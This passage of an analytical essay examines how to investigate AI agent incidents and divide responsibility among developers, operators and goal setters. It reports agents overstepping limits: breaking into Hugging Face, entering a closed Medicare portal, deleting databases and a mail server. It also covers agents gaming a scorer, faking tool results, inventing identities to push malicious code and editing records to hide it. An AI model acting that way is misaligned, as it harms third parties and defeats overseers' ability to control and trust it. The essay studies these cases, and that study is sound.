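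A software agent may be able to edit its own logs, which a crashed aeroplane can't do to its flight recorder. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that real oversight has to use "reliable and unmodifiable sources" and not the agent's own report. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that checks written into the agent's own process have a related weakness. The same team changes the agent and the check at the same time and under the same pressure, so a fault can disable both. Outsiders then have little reason to accept the resulting evidence. For a coding agent, it would be better for the database provider, or a separate system that passes on the agent's requests, to keep the record.

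Files that agents create can look like independent evidence too. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested an export of the list. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record of who created the file, and from what, would have exposed the mistake.

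Reid and colleagues also recommend recording both the message each agent received and how the agent interpreted it. An investigator could then see where a fabrication like o3's first entered the work. But the agent would have to generate the interpretation itself, so the investigator would need to check that part of the log too.

An investigator also needs to know whose agent it was. Reid and colleagues identify three ways in which an organisation can find the agent at fault and still be unable to connect it to an accountable owner:

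- The agent acts through a service account that several people share, or that belongs to nobody in particular.
- The agent works for several people, and nobody records which of them it was serving on each task.
- The agent has an identity of its own, but the organisation's systems don't link it to a named person.

If an agent uses an employee's login, the log attributes the agent's actions to the employee. PocketOS's agent carried out the deletion with an access token it had found elsewhere in the system, so investigators relying on the token alone might have traced the deletion to whoever had created the token. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identity, tied to a named owner, and say the technology already exists. Few organisations seem to use it. Huang reports that only 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor, but he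 doesn't name the survey, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Good records still may not identify a single cause. Reid and colleagues conclude that when many agents each take a small, reasonable step and the combination causes harm, the harm is attributable only to the whole group. An owner record remains useful, since the investigator can at least use it to find out whom to ask. Who should bear responsibility is a separate question.

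### Testing for purpose without asking

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a test of purpose that doesn't use the system's account at all. It compares how likely the agent's behaviour made an outcome with how likely the agent could have made it. They use "intention" in a restricted sense, for the state of the world that an agent plans towards. The measure, which they call the intention-quotient, is

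(actual probability − lowest achievable probability) ÷ (highest achievable probability − lowest achievable probability)

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian on a slippery road. The way it is programmed to drive gives a 0.8 probability of a collision. The most careful driving possible would have reduced that to 0.1, and aiming at the pedestrian would have raised it to 0.9. The quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, so the car's behaviour was seven-eighths of the way from the safest available to the most dangerous.

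The denominator, here 0.8, is the scope of agency, or how much difference the agent could have made. If the road were so icy that even the best driving left a probability of 0.75, the scope would be only 0.15 and the quotient 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.33. The danger to the pedestrian is the same in both cases, but in the second the car could have done little to reduce it.

An incident unfolds over many moments, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more control. Suppose the car had a quotient of 0.875 and a scope of 0.8 at one moment, and a quotient of 0.2 and a scope of 0.1 at the next. The weighted average is (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.8. In their experiment, an average quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided the average scope is at least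 0.5. The average scope here is 0.45, so the quotient of 0.8 would not count as evidence of intention.

They tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on an icy road, with a parked truck blocking the view. For the crash itself, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. They then generated similar scenarios by changing the ice, the visibility and how cautiously the pedestrian behaved. With 21 scenarios, the average quotient reached 0.84 and the average scope 0.50, so the method found evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. They also tested two other driving programs. One scored 0.14, clear evidence against intention. The other was still at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the method gave no verdict.

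The first car's scope only just passed the threshold, and with 16 scenarios it had been 0.48. More importantly, adding scenarios changed what the result was about. The car had little control in the actual crash, and the verdict was based on what it would have done in other conditions. The result is good evidence about how the car is disposed to drive, which may be exactly what a regulator wants when deciding whether to leave it on the road, but it is weaker evidence about the crash.

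The choice of comparison also matters. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded driving policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because otherwise the safest policy would be never to move. Somebody has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and a manufacturer and an injured pedestrian may well disagree.

The method needs an accurate model of the surroundings and of the agent's behaviour, which exists for few real incidents. It also ignores the information the agent was acting on. A car that accelerates because a faulty sensor missed a pedestrian might get the same score as one that aims at people. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only to provide incomplete evidence of intention. A high score also doesn't show whether an outcome was the agent's aim or a side effect, since a car built to arrive as early as possible may drive almost as dangerously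 as one built to hit people.

In the Medicare case, the agent could always have stopped, so the lowest achievable probability of entry was 0. If a determined agent could have got in nearly every time, the highest was close to 1. The quotient would then be roughly the proportion of reruns in which the same model entered the portal. A rate of 90% would suggest that entry was not due to chance, but it would not show whether the model had registered a prohibition.

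### Inferring a motive at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. Two reports published in August explain the break-in differently. OpenAI's technical report describes it as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks, and says they inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant solutions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

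The agents could have attacked to steal solutions or to learn how the scorer worked, and the second motive fits the circumstances better. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the required route, and many of the agents in the attack had already concluded that theirs was one of these. A solution would not have helped them, but a way to fool the scorer would have. They also assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents' behaviour makes sense only given this false assumption, which a purely behavioural measure like the intention-quotient would have missed.

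The evidence came mostly from text the agents wrote while acting. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. The researchers could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and compare it with that agent's reasoning and actions. This text is better evidence than a confession because the agents wrote it before anyone had asked them to explain themselves.

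To estimate how common each motive was, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. Because the first two groups overlap so much, these counts hardly distinguish the two explanations. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other attempts for roughly 30%. The researchers add that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete, but probably right about some of the agents.

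The investigators reported other weaknesses. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had also delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, because nobody could have read so much text in six days. Sol made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

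The investigators' confidence also depended on which records they had. OpenAI first gave them transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After two visits they had about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators checked its coverage by taking 100 random messages and looking in the set for the agents that had written them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity.

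Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents had registered that their behaviour was unintended, and found many. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The samples are small, but when agents write such explicit statements and then act anyway, it is hard to argue that they did not recognise the prohibition. The public has no evidence this strong on that point for the Medicare agent.

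The investigators could not test the motive with reruns because the model behind about 95% of the agents was unavailable to them and, according to OpenAI, to its own researchers. The agents' behavior provides only limited evidence. Their activity against Hugging Face fell after they found nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect if they wanted information about it. But many agents stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside shut them down, and that alone would have reduced the activity.

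Wijk and colleagues also could not say why the agents tended to behave like this, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where they can, and to judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower investigation.

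## Dividing responsibility between those who set the goal and the system that chose the means

Organisations that use AI agents don't agree on who should answer when one makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that the Wharton business school asked more than 1,000 managers, executives and owners. The employee using the agent, that person's manager and the company's risk team each got about a quarter of the answers. Roughly one respondent in ten blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Any of these parties could be responsible in a given case, depending on what people told the agent to do, what they let it do and what it did beyond that.

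Once an investigator has established what the system did, she can work through four steps:

1. Write down the goal, limits, permissions and tools that people gave the system, as they stood before the incident.
2. Find the harmful step, and decide whether the harm lay in the task, in a single operation, or only in the outcome of many operations together.
3. Decide whether people had ordered that step, permitted it, left it open or forbidden it, or whether the system took it because its task was impossible.
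4. Ask who could have foreseen a step of that kind, and who could have prevented it.

### What people gave the system

For the first step, the investigator should rely on documents that predate the incident, because people who have seen the damage may remember their instructions as clearer than they were. She should also distinguish what the agent was permitted to do from what its tools let it do. An agent connected to a company's payment system is able to pay anyone, but the finance director may have allowed it to pay only approved suppliers.

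In the Medicare case, responsibility depends heavily on whether OpenAI's instruction to its agent included the words "publicly available". According to The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI*, OpenAI told the agent to gather publicly available information about spending on medicine. If those words were in the instruction, OpenAI had set a limit that excluded the closed files. If the journalist added them, OpenAI may have set no limit at all. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the instruction.

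### Task, operation and outcome

Huang argues that people usually authorise an agent at a different level from the one where harm occurs. They describe a task in ordinary language, and the software then controls single operations, for example by limiting which commands the agent can run and requiring confirmation for some of them. The consequences accumulate at the level of outcomes, which often nobody has authorised.

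One of Huang's examples comes from Amazon, which in 2025 told its engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting a live environment was the right way to fix a problem. Huang adds that a user might approve 47 operations one after another without ever seeing what they will lead to.

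The level at which something went wrong matters because different people control different levels. The goal setter writes the task, and whoever configures the agent decides which operations it can perform. If each operation was reasonable on its own and only their combined effect did harm, the investigator has to ask whether it was anyone's job to monitor that effect.

Drawing on a Google DeepMind framework, Huang proposes that people delegate a task only if they can specify its outcome and check it automatically. Otherwise, he says, they have given the agent a licence rather than a task. This rule would help with deleted databases, but it would not have prevented the Medicare entry. OpenAI wanted a spending figure, and a correct figure from the closed files would have passed a check on the outcome. The harm lay in the single operation that got round the portal's block, so the goal setter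 also needed to limit the means.

### Five ways a harmful step can relate to its instructions

The table sets out the classes for the third step. An incident can belong to more than one of them.

| Class | How to recognise it | A real case | Whom to question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The system did what the instruction said, and that was harmful | A retailer's agent sent customers false refund messages | Whoever wrote the instruction, and whoever let it run unchecked |
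| Permitted | Nobody asked for the step, but the system had permission for steps of that sort | An agent deleted its owner's mail server | Whoever granted the permission |
| Left open | No instruction or permission dealt with the step | Agents in a British government test targeted real people | The goal setter, then the developer |
| Forbidden | The goal setter, or someone else with the right to do so, had ruled the step out | The Replit agent deleted records; OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal | The developer, and whoever relied on words alone to enforce the limit |
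| Response to an impossible task | The system could not reach the goal within its limits | Some runs of the same British test | Whoever set up the task |

The refund messages are an example of a harmful order. An employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee made the mistake, but a trial on ten customers or a cap on messages per hour would have limited the damage. Those safeguards were probably the responsibility of whoever connected the agent to the full customer list. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so benefits from such stories. She did not name the retailer or give the wording of the instruction. If the employee had left something out instead of writing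 something wrong, the case would belong under "left open".

The deleted mail server comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, files and a command line, with no restrictions on which tools they could use. Someone other than its owner drew one agent, Ash, into a dispute about keeping a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it deleted the owner's whole mail server, without the owner's knowledge and without properly checking that the secret was gone.

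Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame but don't choose among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent an unrestricted command line, and the company that trained the model. The classification narrows the list a little, because under it the owner and the developers are the first to question. Together they had allowed the agent to run any command. The person who made the request would be a stronger candidate for blame if he had expected Ash to go so far.

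### The British test

The best-documented case of a system choosing a step that people had not specified comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks by having them break into simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers one exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

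In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the instructions listed which networks were in scope but did not cover how the agents could use the public internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's technical report as saying the agents were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

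However, failing to forbid an action is not the same as permitting it. A locksmith who agrees to test a shop's locks doesn't need to be told not to threaten the neighbours. The agents also took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, even though those runs had no explicit prohibition either. The missing instruction made the misconduct easier but does not fully explain it.

Some of the runs also belong under "impossible task", because AISI had misconfigured the instructions and the agent wrongly concluded that it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. Chaos Labs says the error marked the intended entry point as off limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face. But it also found agents overstepping in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the error explains only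 part of the behaviour.

### Limits that were lost, and limits set by others

The Replit user had put his limits in writing, and the deletion plainly broke them. Huang describes a less simple case at Meta. A researcher gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that condition, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to shut the process down by hand.

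The researcher had clearly forbidden the deletions, but when the agent made them, it was probably working from text that no longer included her instruction. Most of the questions should therefore go to the people who designed software that could lose her instruction and keep running when she tried to stop it.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia had set the limit and OpenAI had no power to lift it, so the investigator should record each limit and who set it.

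### Who could have foreseen and prevented it

AISI identified much of its own share of the responsibility. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Fine-grained network controls were a familiar precaution, since AISI says it already uses them in all its other evaluations. It also had no person or program monitoring the runs as they happened. Its security team noticed only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

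The developers also bear some responsibility. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave acceptably) needed instructions against deceiving people. This means it relied on the work of Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether that was reasonable depends on what the two companies had told AISI and what their own tests had found. The companies can fairly reply that AISI chose to switch off their filters, but those filters were meant to block hacking, and an agent that invents people to win an argument has a problem that goes beyond hacking.

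The person who could foresee a harm is not always the one who could prevent it. An engineer may know that an agent tends to work around refusals but have no say over where the company uses it, while the manager who decides that may not know about the tendency. The investigator should then ask whether the engineer passed on a warning and whether the manager asked for one.

Everett Lupton, a lawyer, told Live Science that when nobody can follow every action a system takes, a company can limit access, keep detailed logs, require approval for sensitive steps, and stop the system automatically when something unusual happens. According to Infobae, Kwon said OpenAI's new internet alarm let the company tell the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another unauthorised entry. That shows the alarm helps with disclosure, but it did not prevent the entry.

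Services Australia could also have prevented the entry by retiring the old portal. That is a fair point for a security review, but it doesn't reduce what OpenAI has to answer for, because weak security isn't permission to enter.

### When the system should refuse

In the cases so far, the system has chosen a bad way to pursue an acceptable goal. A person can also give a bad instruction that the system would do better not to follow. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys is unsafe. They want machines that can refuse, give their reasons, and in some cases let the user insist. A user who insists would have to show that she has the authority to do so and accept liability for the result.

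| Ground for refusing | Example | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | A robot can't make a sandwich because the house has no food | No |
| Danger to the user | A medical robot refuses a risky approach that a surgeon thinks necessary | Yes |
| Danger to others | An industrial robot would endanger workers nearby | No |
| Damage to the machine | A robot taxi would have to drive off-road | In an emergency |
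| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | An assistant refuses to send phishing emails | Yes |
| Inefficiency | Another robot already has the job of cleaning the floor | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues are not quite consistent about danger to the user. In their summary, the user can insist despite the danger, but they also say that a blind person should not be able to make a robot guide dog cross in front of a car that is running a red light. The difference may be that the surgeon understands the risk and the blind person can't see the car. If so, whether a user can insist depends on whether she knows what risk she is accepting.

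I think their rule on illegal and unethical acts is the weak point of the scheme.

They don't let a user override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers have not agreed to the risk. The people who would receive the phishing emails have not agreed to anything either, and the sender's acceptance of liability does little for them. The same is true of Services Australia. If OpenAI's agent had refused to enter the portal because the entry was illegal, this rule would have let OpenAI insist, although OpenAI had no right to open the files. It would be more consistent to let users override only refusals that protect themselves or their own property.

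A system's warning or refusal changes who must answer for what follows. If the system warns the user and she insists, the harmful step counts as something she ordered, and she can no longer claim that she didn't foresee the result. If the system refuses and the refusal does harm, as when a self-driving taxi won't make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital, the person to question is whoever wrote the rule.

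An agent should also refuse an impossible task. An agent in one of the runs that AISI misconfigured could have reported that it had found no solution within scope, and the Medicare agent could have reported that it could not get the figure. Slavkovik and colleagues would have the machine also report what it tried and what happened, and AISI would have learned of its mistake from that report.

Current agents can refuse, but not reliably. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. Another refused a direct request for a person's Social Security number, then disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email thread.

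### Degree of responsibility

Several people and choices usually contribute to a harm, and measuring how much each one mattered would be useful. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened without a given contribution. This test fails when the other contributions would have been enough to cause the harm. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, for example, no single vote made the difference, yet the votes clearly caused the victory.

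Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting. Let k be the fewest other things that would have to change before a factor became decisive. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1)

and anything that was not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one remaining vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for him is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1.

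Suppose an agent breaks into a customer database. The break-in could happen only if the agent chose to attempt it and had either of two credentials, A or B. The operator had supplied both credentials.

| Factor | What else must change before it is decisive | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Credential A | Somebody removes credential B | 1 | 1/2 |
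| Credential B | Somebody removes credential A | 1 | 1/2 |

These scores add up to 2, and the six voters' scores add up to 6, so they can't be shares of a whole. A judge who wants to split the damages therefore needs another rule. Each score measures how close the outcome came to depending on a single factor, and an outcome can depend completely on several factors at once. The agent's score of 1 doesn't lower the goal setter's score, which is also 1 if there would have been no break-in without the task.

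The scores also depend on what the investigator counts as a factor. If the operator had supplied ten credentials, each would score only 1/10, as if granting more access made the operator less responsible. The investigator can avoid this by treating the decision to supply access as one factor. That decision scores 1, because without it the agent would have had no credentials.

Better records can also change the scores. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's rock getting there first. In a crude model that records only who threw, each child scores 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0. If the logs show that the agent got in with credential A and never tried B, a more detailed model likewise gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Chockler and Halpern note that Suzy's score goes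 back to 1/2 if the model excludes the possibility that Billy's accurate throw misses, so the person who builds even the detailed model must still choose which possibilities to allow.

The formula does not distinguish an ordinary request from an outrageous response to it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since people tend to pick the unusual factor as the cause. Asking for a spending figure is normal and breaking into a website is not, which is probably why most people would call the break-in the cause of the Medicare incident even if the formula gives both a score of 1.

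### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define degree of responsibility on the assumption that everyone knows all the facts. To measure blame, they account for what a person believed before acting. They take each situation she thought possible, multiply its probability by the degree of responsibility her act would have in it, and add up the results.

Say a goal setter is about to start an agent, and her act would be decisive if the agent went on to misbehave. If she believes there is a 1% chance of misconduct, her degree of blame is

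0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

If reports of earlier incidents have led her to put the chance of misconduct at 30%, her degree of blame is 0.3. Her degree of responsibility for any misconduct that follows is 1 in both cases, but her degree of blame is thirty times higher in the second. Degrees of blame also need not add up to 1. If five people each had to approve the run and all believed the 30% figure, each would score 0.3, for a total of 1.5.

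If used carelessly, this measure would reward people for not finding out about risks. Chockler and Halpern address this with the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so his degree of blame is 0 when calculated from his actual beliefs. But the medical literature documents the danger, and a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high when calculated from the beliefs he should have had. With AI agents, much of the argument will likewise be about what the goal setter should have believed at the time.

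Misconduct occurred in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%, and in 1 of its 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%. Anyone who repeated the exercise under the same conditions would have to use roughly these rates as a starting estimate. They are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI did not have these figures in July, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, so what AISI should have expected depends partly on how much it had heard about the break-in by then.

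Luck affects responsibility more than blame. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a researcher whose Mythos run went well was as much to blame for the risk as a colleague whose run went wrong.

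Chockler and Halpern's definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, though they say moral judgement needs both. The measure also doesn't account for how bad the outcome is, so a 1% chance of losing an address book scores the same as a 1% chance of killing somebody. It is most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about OpenAI's blame can use it to find out whether they differ over what the company should have expected or over how much its decision mattered.

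### Two conditions for human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what must be true of a system beforehand for people to remain in control of it, and therefore responsible, while it acts on its own. Their account grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons and adapts a theory of what it takes for people to control their own actions.

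"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" sets two necessary conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can always be traced back to at least one person who is involved in designing or operating it and can appreciate what it can really do.

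Having a person present is not enough to satisfy these conditions. Somebody whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on is part of the process but has too little information to control it. Causing the outcome through a deliberate act isn't enough either if the person doesn't understand the system's capabilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who died in 2016 when his car, driving itself, mistook a white truck for sky. The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the truck. It met the tracing condition only if the driver or someone at the manufacturer understood that it could make such a mistake.

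The Medicare agent failed the tracking condition on any reading of the incident. The closed files were a reason to stop, and OpenAI says it agrees, but the agent carried on. Whether the tracing condition was met is less certain. OpenAI's staff chose the model, its task and its access, but the public doesn't know whether any of them understood that the model might break into a website to finish a piece of research.

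Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend the conditions as design requirements, so a company can't use its failure to meet them as an excuse. Someone at the company still decided to run the system, even if nobody there understands what it may do. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control can be unfair, and hard to enforce in court.

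### How far responsibility stays with people

Security executive Loris Degioanni told Live Science that people "set the goals and provision the means", while agents decide how to reach those goals. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left in their instructions. The Irish Times goes further and compares blaming the agent to blaming a bullet for a shooting. OpenAI's staff chose the assignment and the safeguards, so the newspaper asks who sent the agent, why they didn't restrain it and why they didn't act sooner.

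There are good reasons for this view. Only people can change the task, withdraw the access or pay for the damage. They also choose to use an agent because it will find its own way to a result, so it would be odd if they could take the benefit and disown the damage. Companies that supervised their agents least would also find it easiest to use the agents' independence as an excuse.

The bullet is a poor comparison, though, because a bullet doesn't select its target. The Irish Times makes a better one when it observes that if an employee had done what the agent did, people would argue only about how to divide the blame between him and his superiors, which implies that some of it would be his. When an agent takes the employee's place, his share of the blame doesn't obviously pass to the superiors, who may have done nothing worse than before.

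The British test counts against the newspaper's other claim, that the break-in should have surprised nobody because an agent that hasn't been told not to hack will naturally hack. Most of the agents in that test behaved acceptably without an explicit ban, and AISI, whose job is to test such models, did not anticipate how far the others would go. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that agents trying to satisfy several people at once produced outcomes for which "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility".

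Separating answerability from blame resolves part of this disagreement. Whoever sets the goal and supplies the means owes the people affected an explanation, even if she could not have foreseen what the agent would do. She is to blame only if she had reason to expect something of the kind, though not necessarily the particular website or trick. OpenAI had reason in June to expect that an agent might get around a refusal, and this summer's incidents have since made that risk hard to miss. It was less predictable that an agent would invent people to wear down a volunteer programmer, and AISI can fairly claim that the first such case surprised it.

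## Finding who must answer when no human chose the harmful act

Sometimes a system does harm in a way nobody could have expected, even though everyone who built and used it took reasonable care. The usual grounds for blame then apply to nobody. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is responsible in such cases, and much of their disagreement is about what responsibility involves.

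### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines, where responsibility depends on what the manual says the operator should expect. If a man burns his house down with a candle that is working normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that goes on learning after its sale upsets this division. Matthias imagines a robot dog that finds out by experiment that galloping saves its battery. It gallops through a flat and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents never asked it to. More careful engineering would not have removed the problem entirely, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument can be set out in five premises:

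1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Some machines learn while in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control everything they do.
3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for the harm.
5. People will not give up such machines.

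If all five are true, harms will keep occurring for which somebody ought to be responsible and nobody justly can be.

Matthias argues for premises 1, 2 and 5, and mostly takes the other two for granted. Premise 4 needs more defence than he gives it, because he also describes a loss for which nobody must be responsible. In his example, a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society blames no one and shares the cost, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. Matthias needs to explain why the child's injury is not another such accident. He stresses that learning machines are spreading into every area of life, which makes the total harm more worrying but doesn't show that someone must be responsible in any single case.

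He also treats answerability and blameworthiness together, and requires control for both. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later distinguished four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They read Matthias as describing the culpability gap, the risk that nobody can legitimately be blamed.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a version of the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and nothing malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no human pilot.

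The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. Even if they didn't, a system that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, but the officer has less control over who dies as the weapon does more of the target selection itself.

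The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind people find morally compelling. Keeping a robot from playing chess online, for example, would not satisfy a victim's relatives. A machine that could suffer in the right way would also be someone whose death in battle mattered, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight.

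Sparrow therefore defends premise 3, which Matthias did not. He also defends premise 4, at least for war. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But he rejects premise 5. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, while Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons unless someone can be held responsible for the weapons' decisions.

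Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are too immature to be responsible for what they do. The comparison also suggests a reply, because most people would blame a commander for sending children into battle at all, whatever they did there. If using an autonomous weapon is wrong for the reason Sparrow gives, an officer who knows this and uses one is also at fault. But that doesn't make the officer responsible for the particular killing, which is what the relatives are asking about.

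Johannes Himmelreich tries to close this distance by denying premise 2. According to Oimann and Tollon's summary in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander who cannot control whether a weapon does a certain harm can still control the *risk* that it will. This seems right when people know roughly what might go wrong, but it helps less when nobody had thought of that kind of harm.

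### Answering without being at fault

In 2024 Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replied that these cases have an abundance of responsible people, and no gap. By responsibility he means answerability, and he proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- she caused it or contributed to it, and
- she had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this answerability strict because she may have to answer even if she did not fail in that duty. He denies premise 1 for one kind of responsibility, holding that a person may have to answer for something she could not have prevented.

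Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child, and Kiener assumes that the driver was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident. But the driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can therefore ask him to explain what happened, to assure them that he took care and to acknowledge his part in it. A few sentences may be enough. He owes them this even if they already know that he was not at fault, because they may need to hear it from him.

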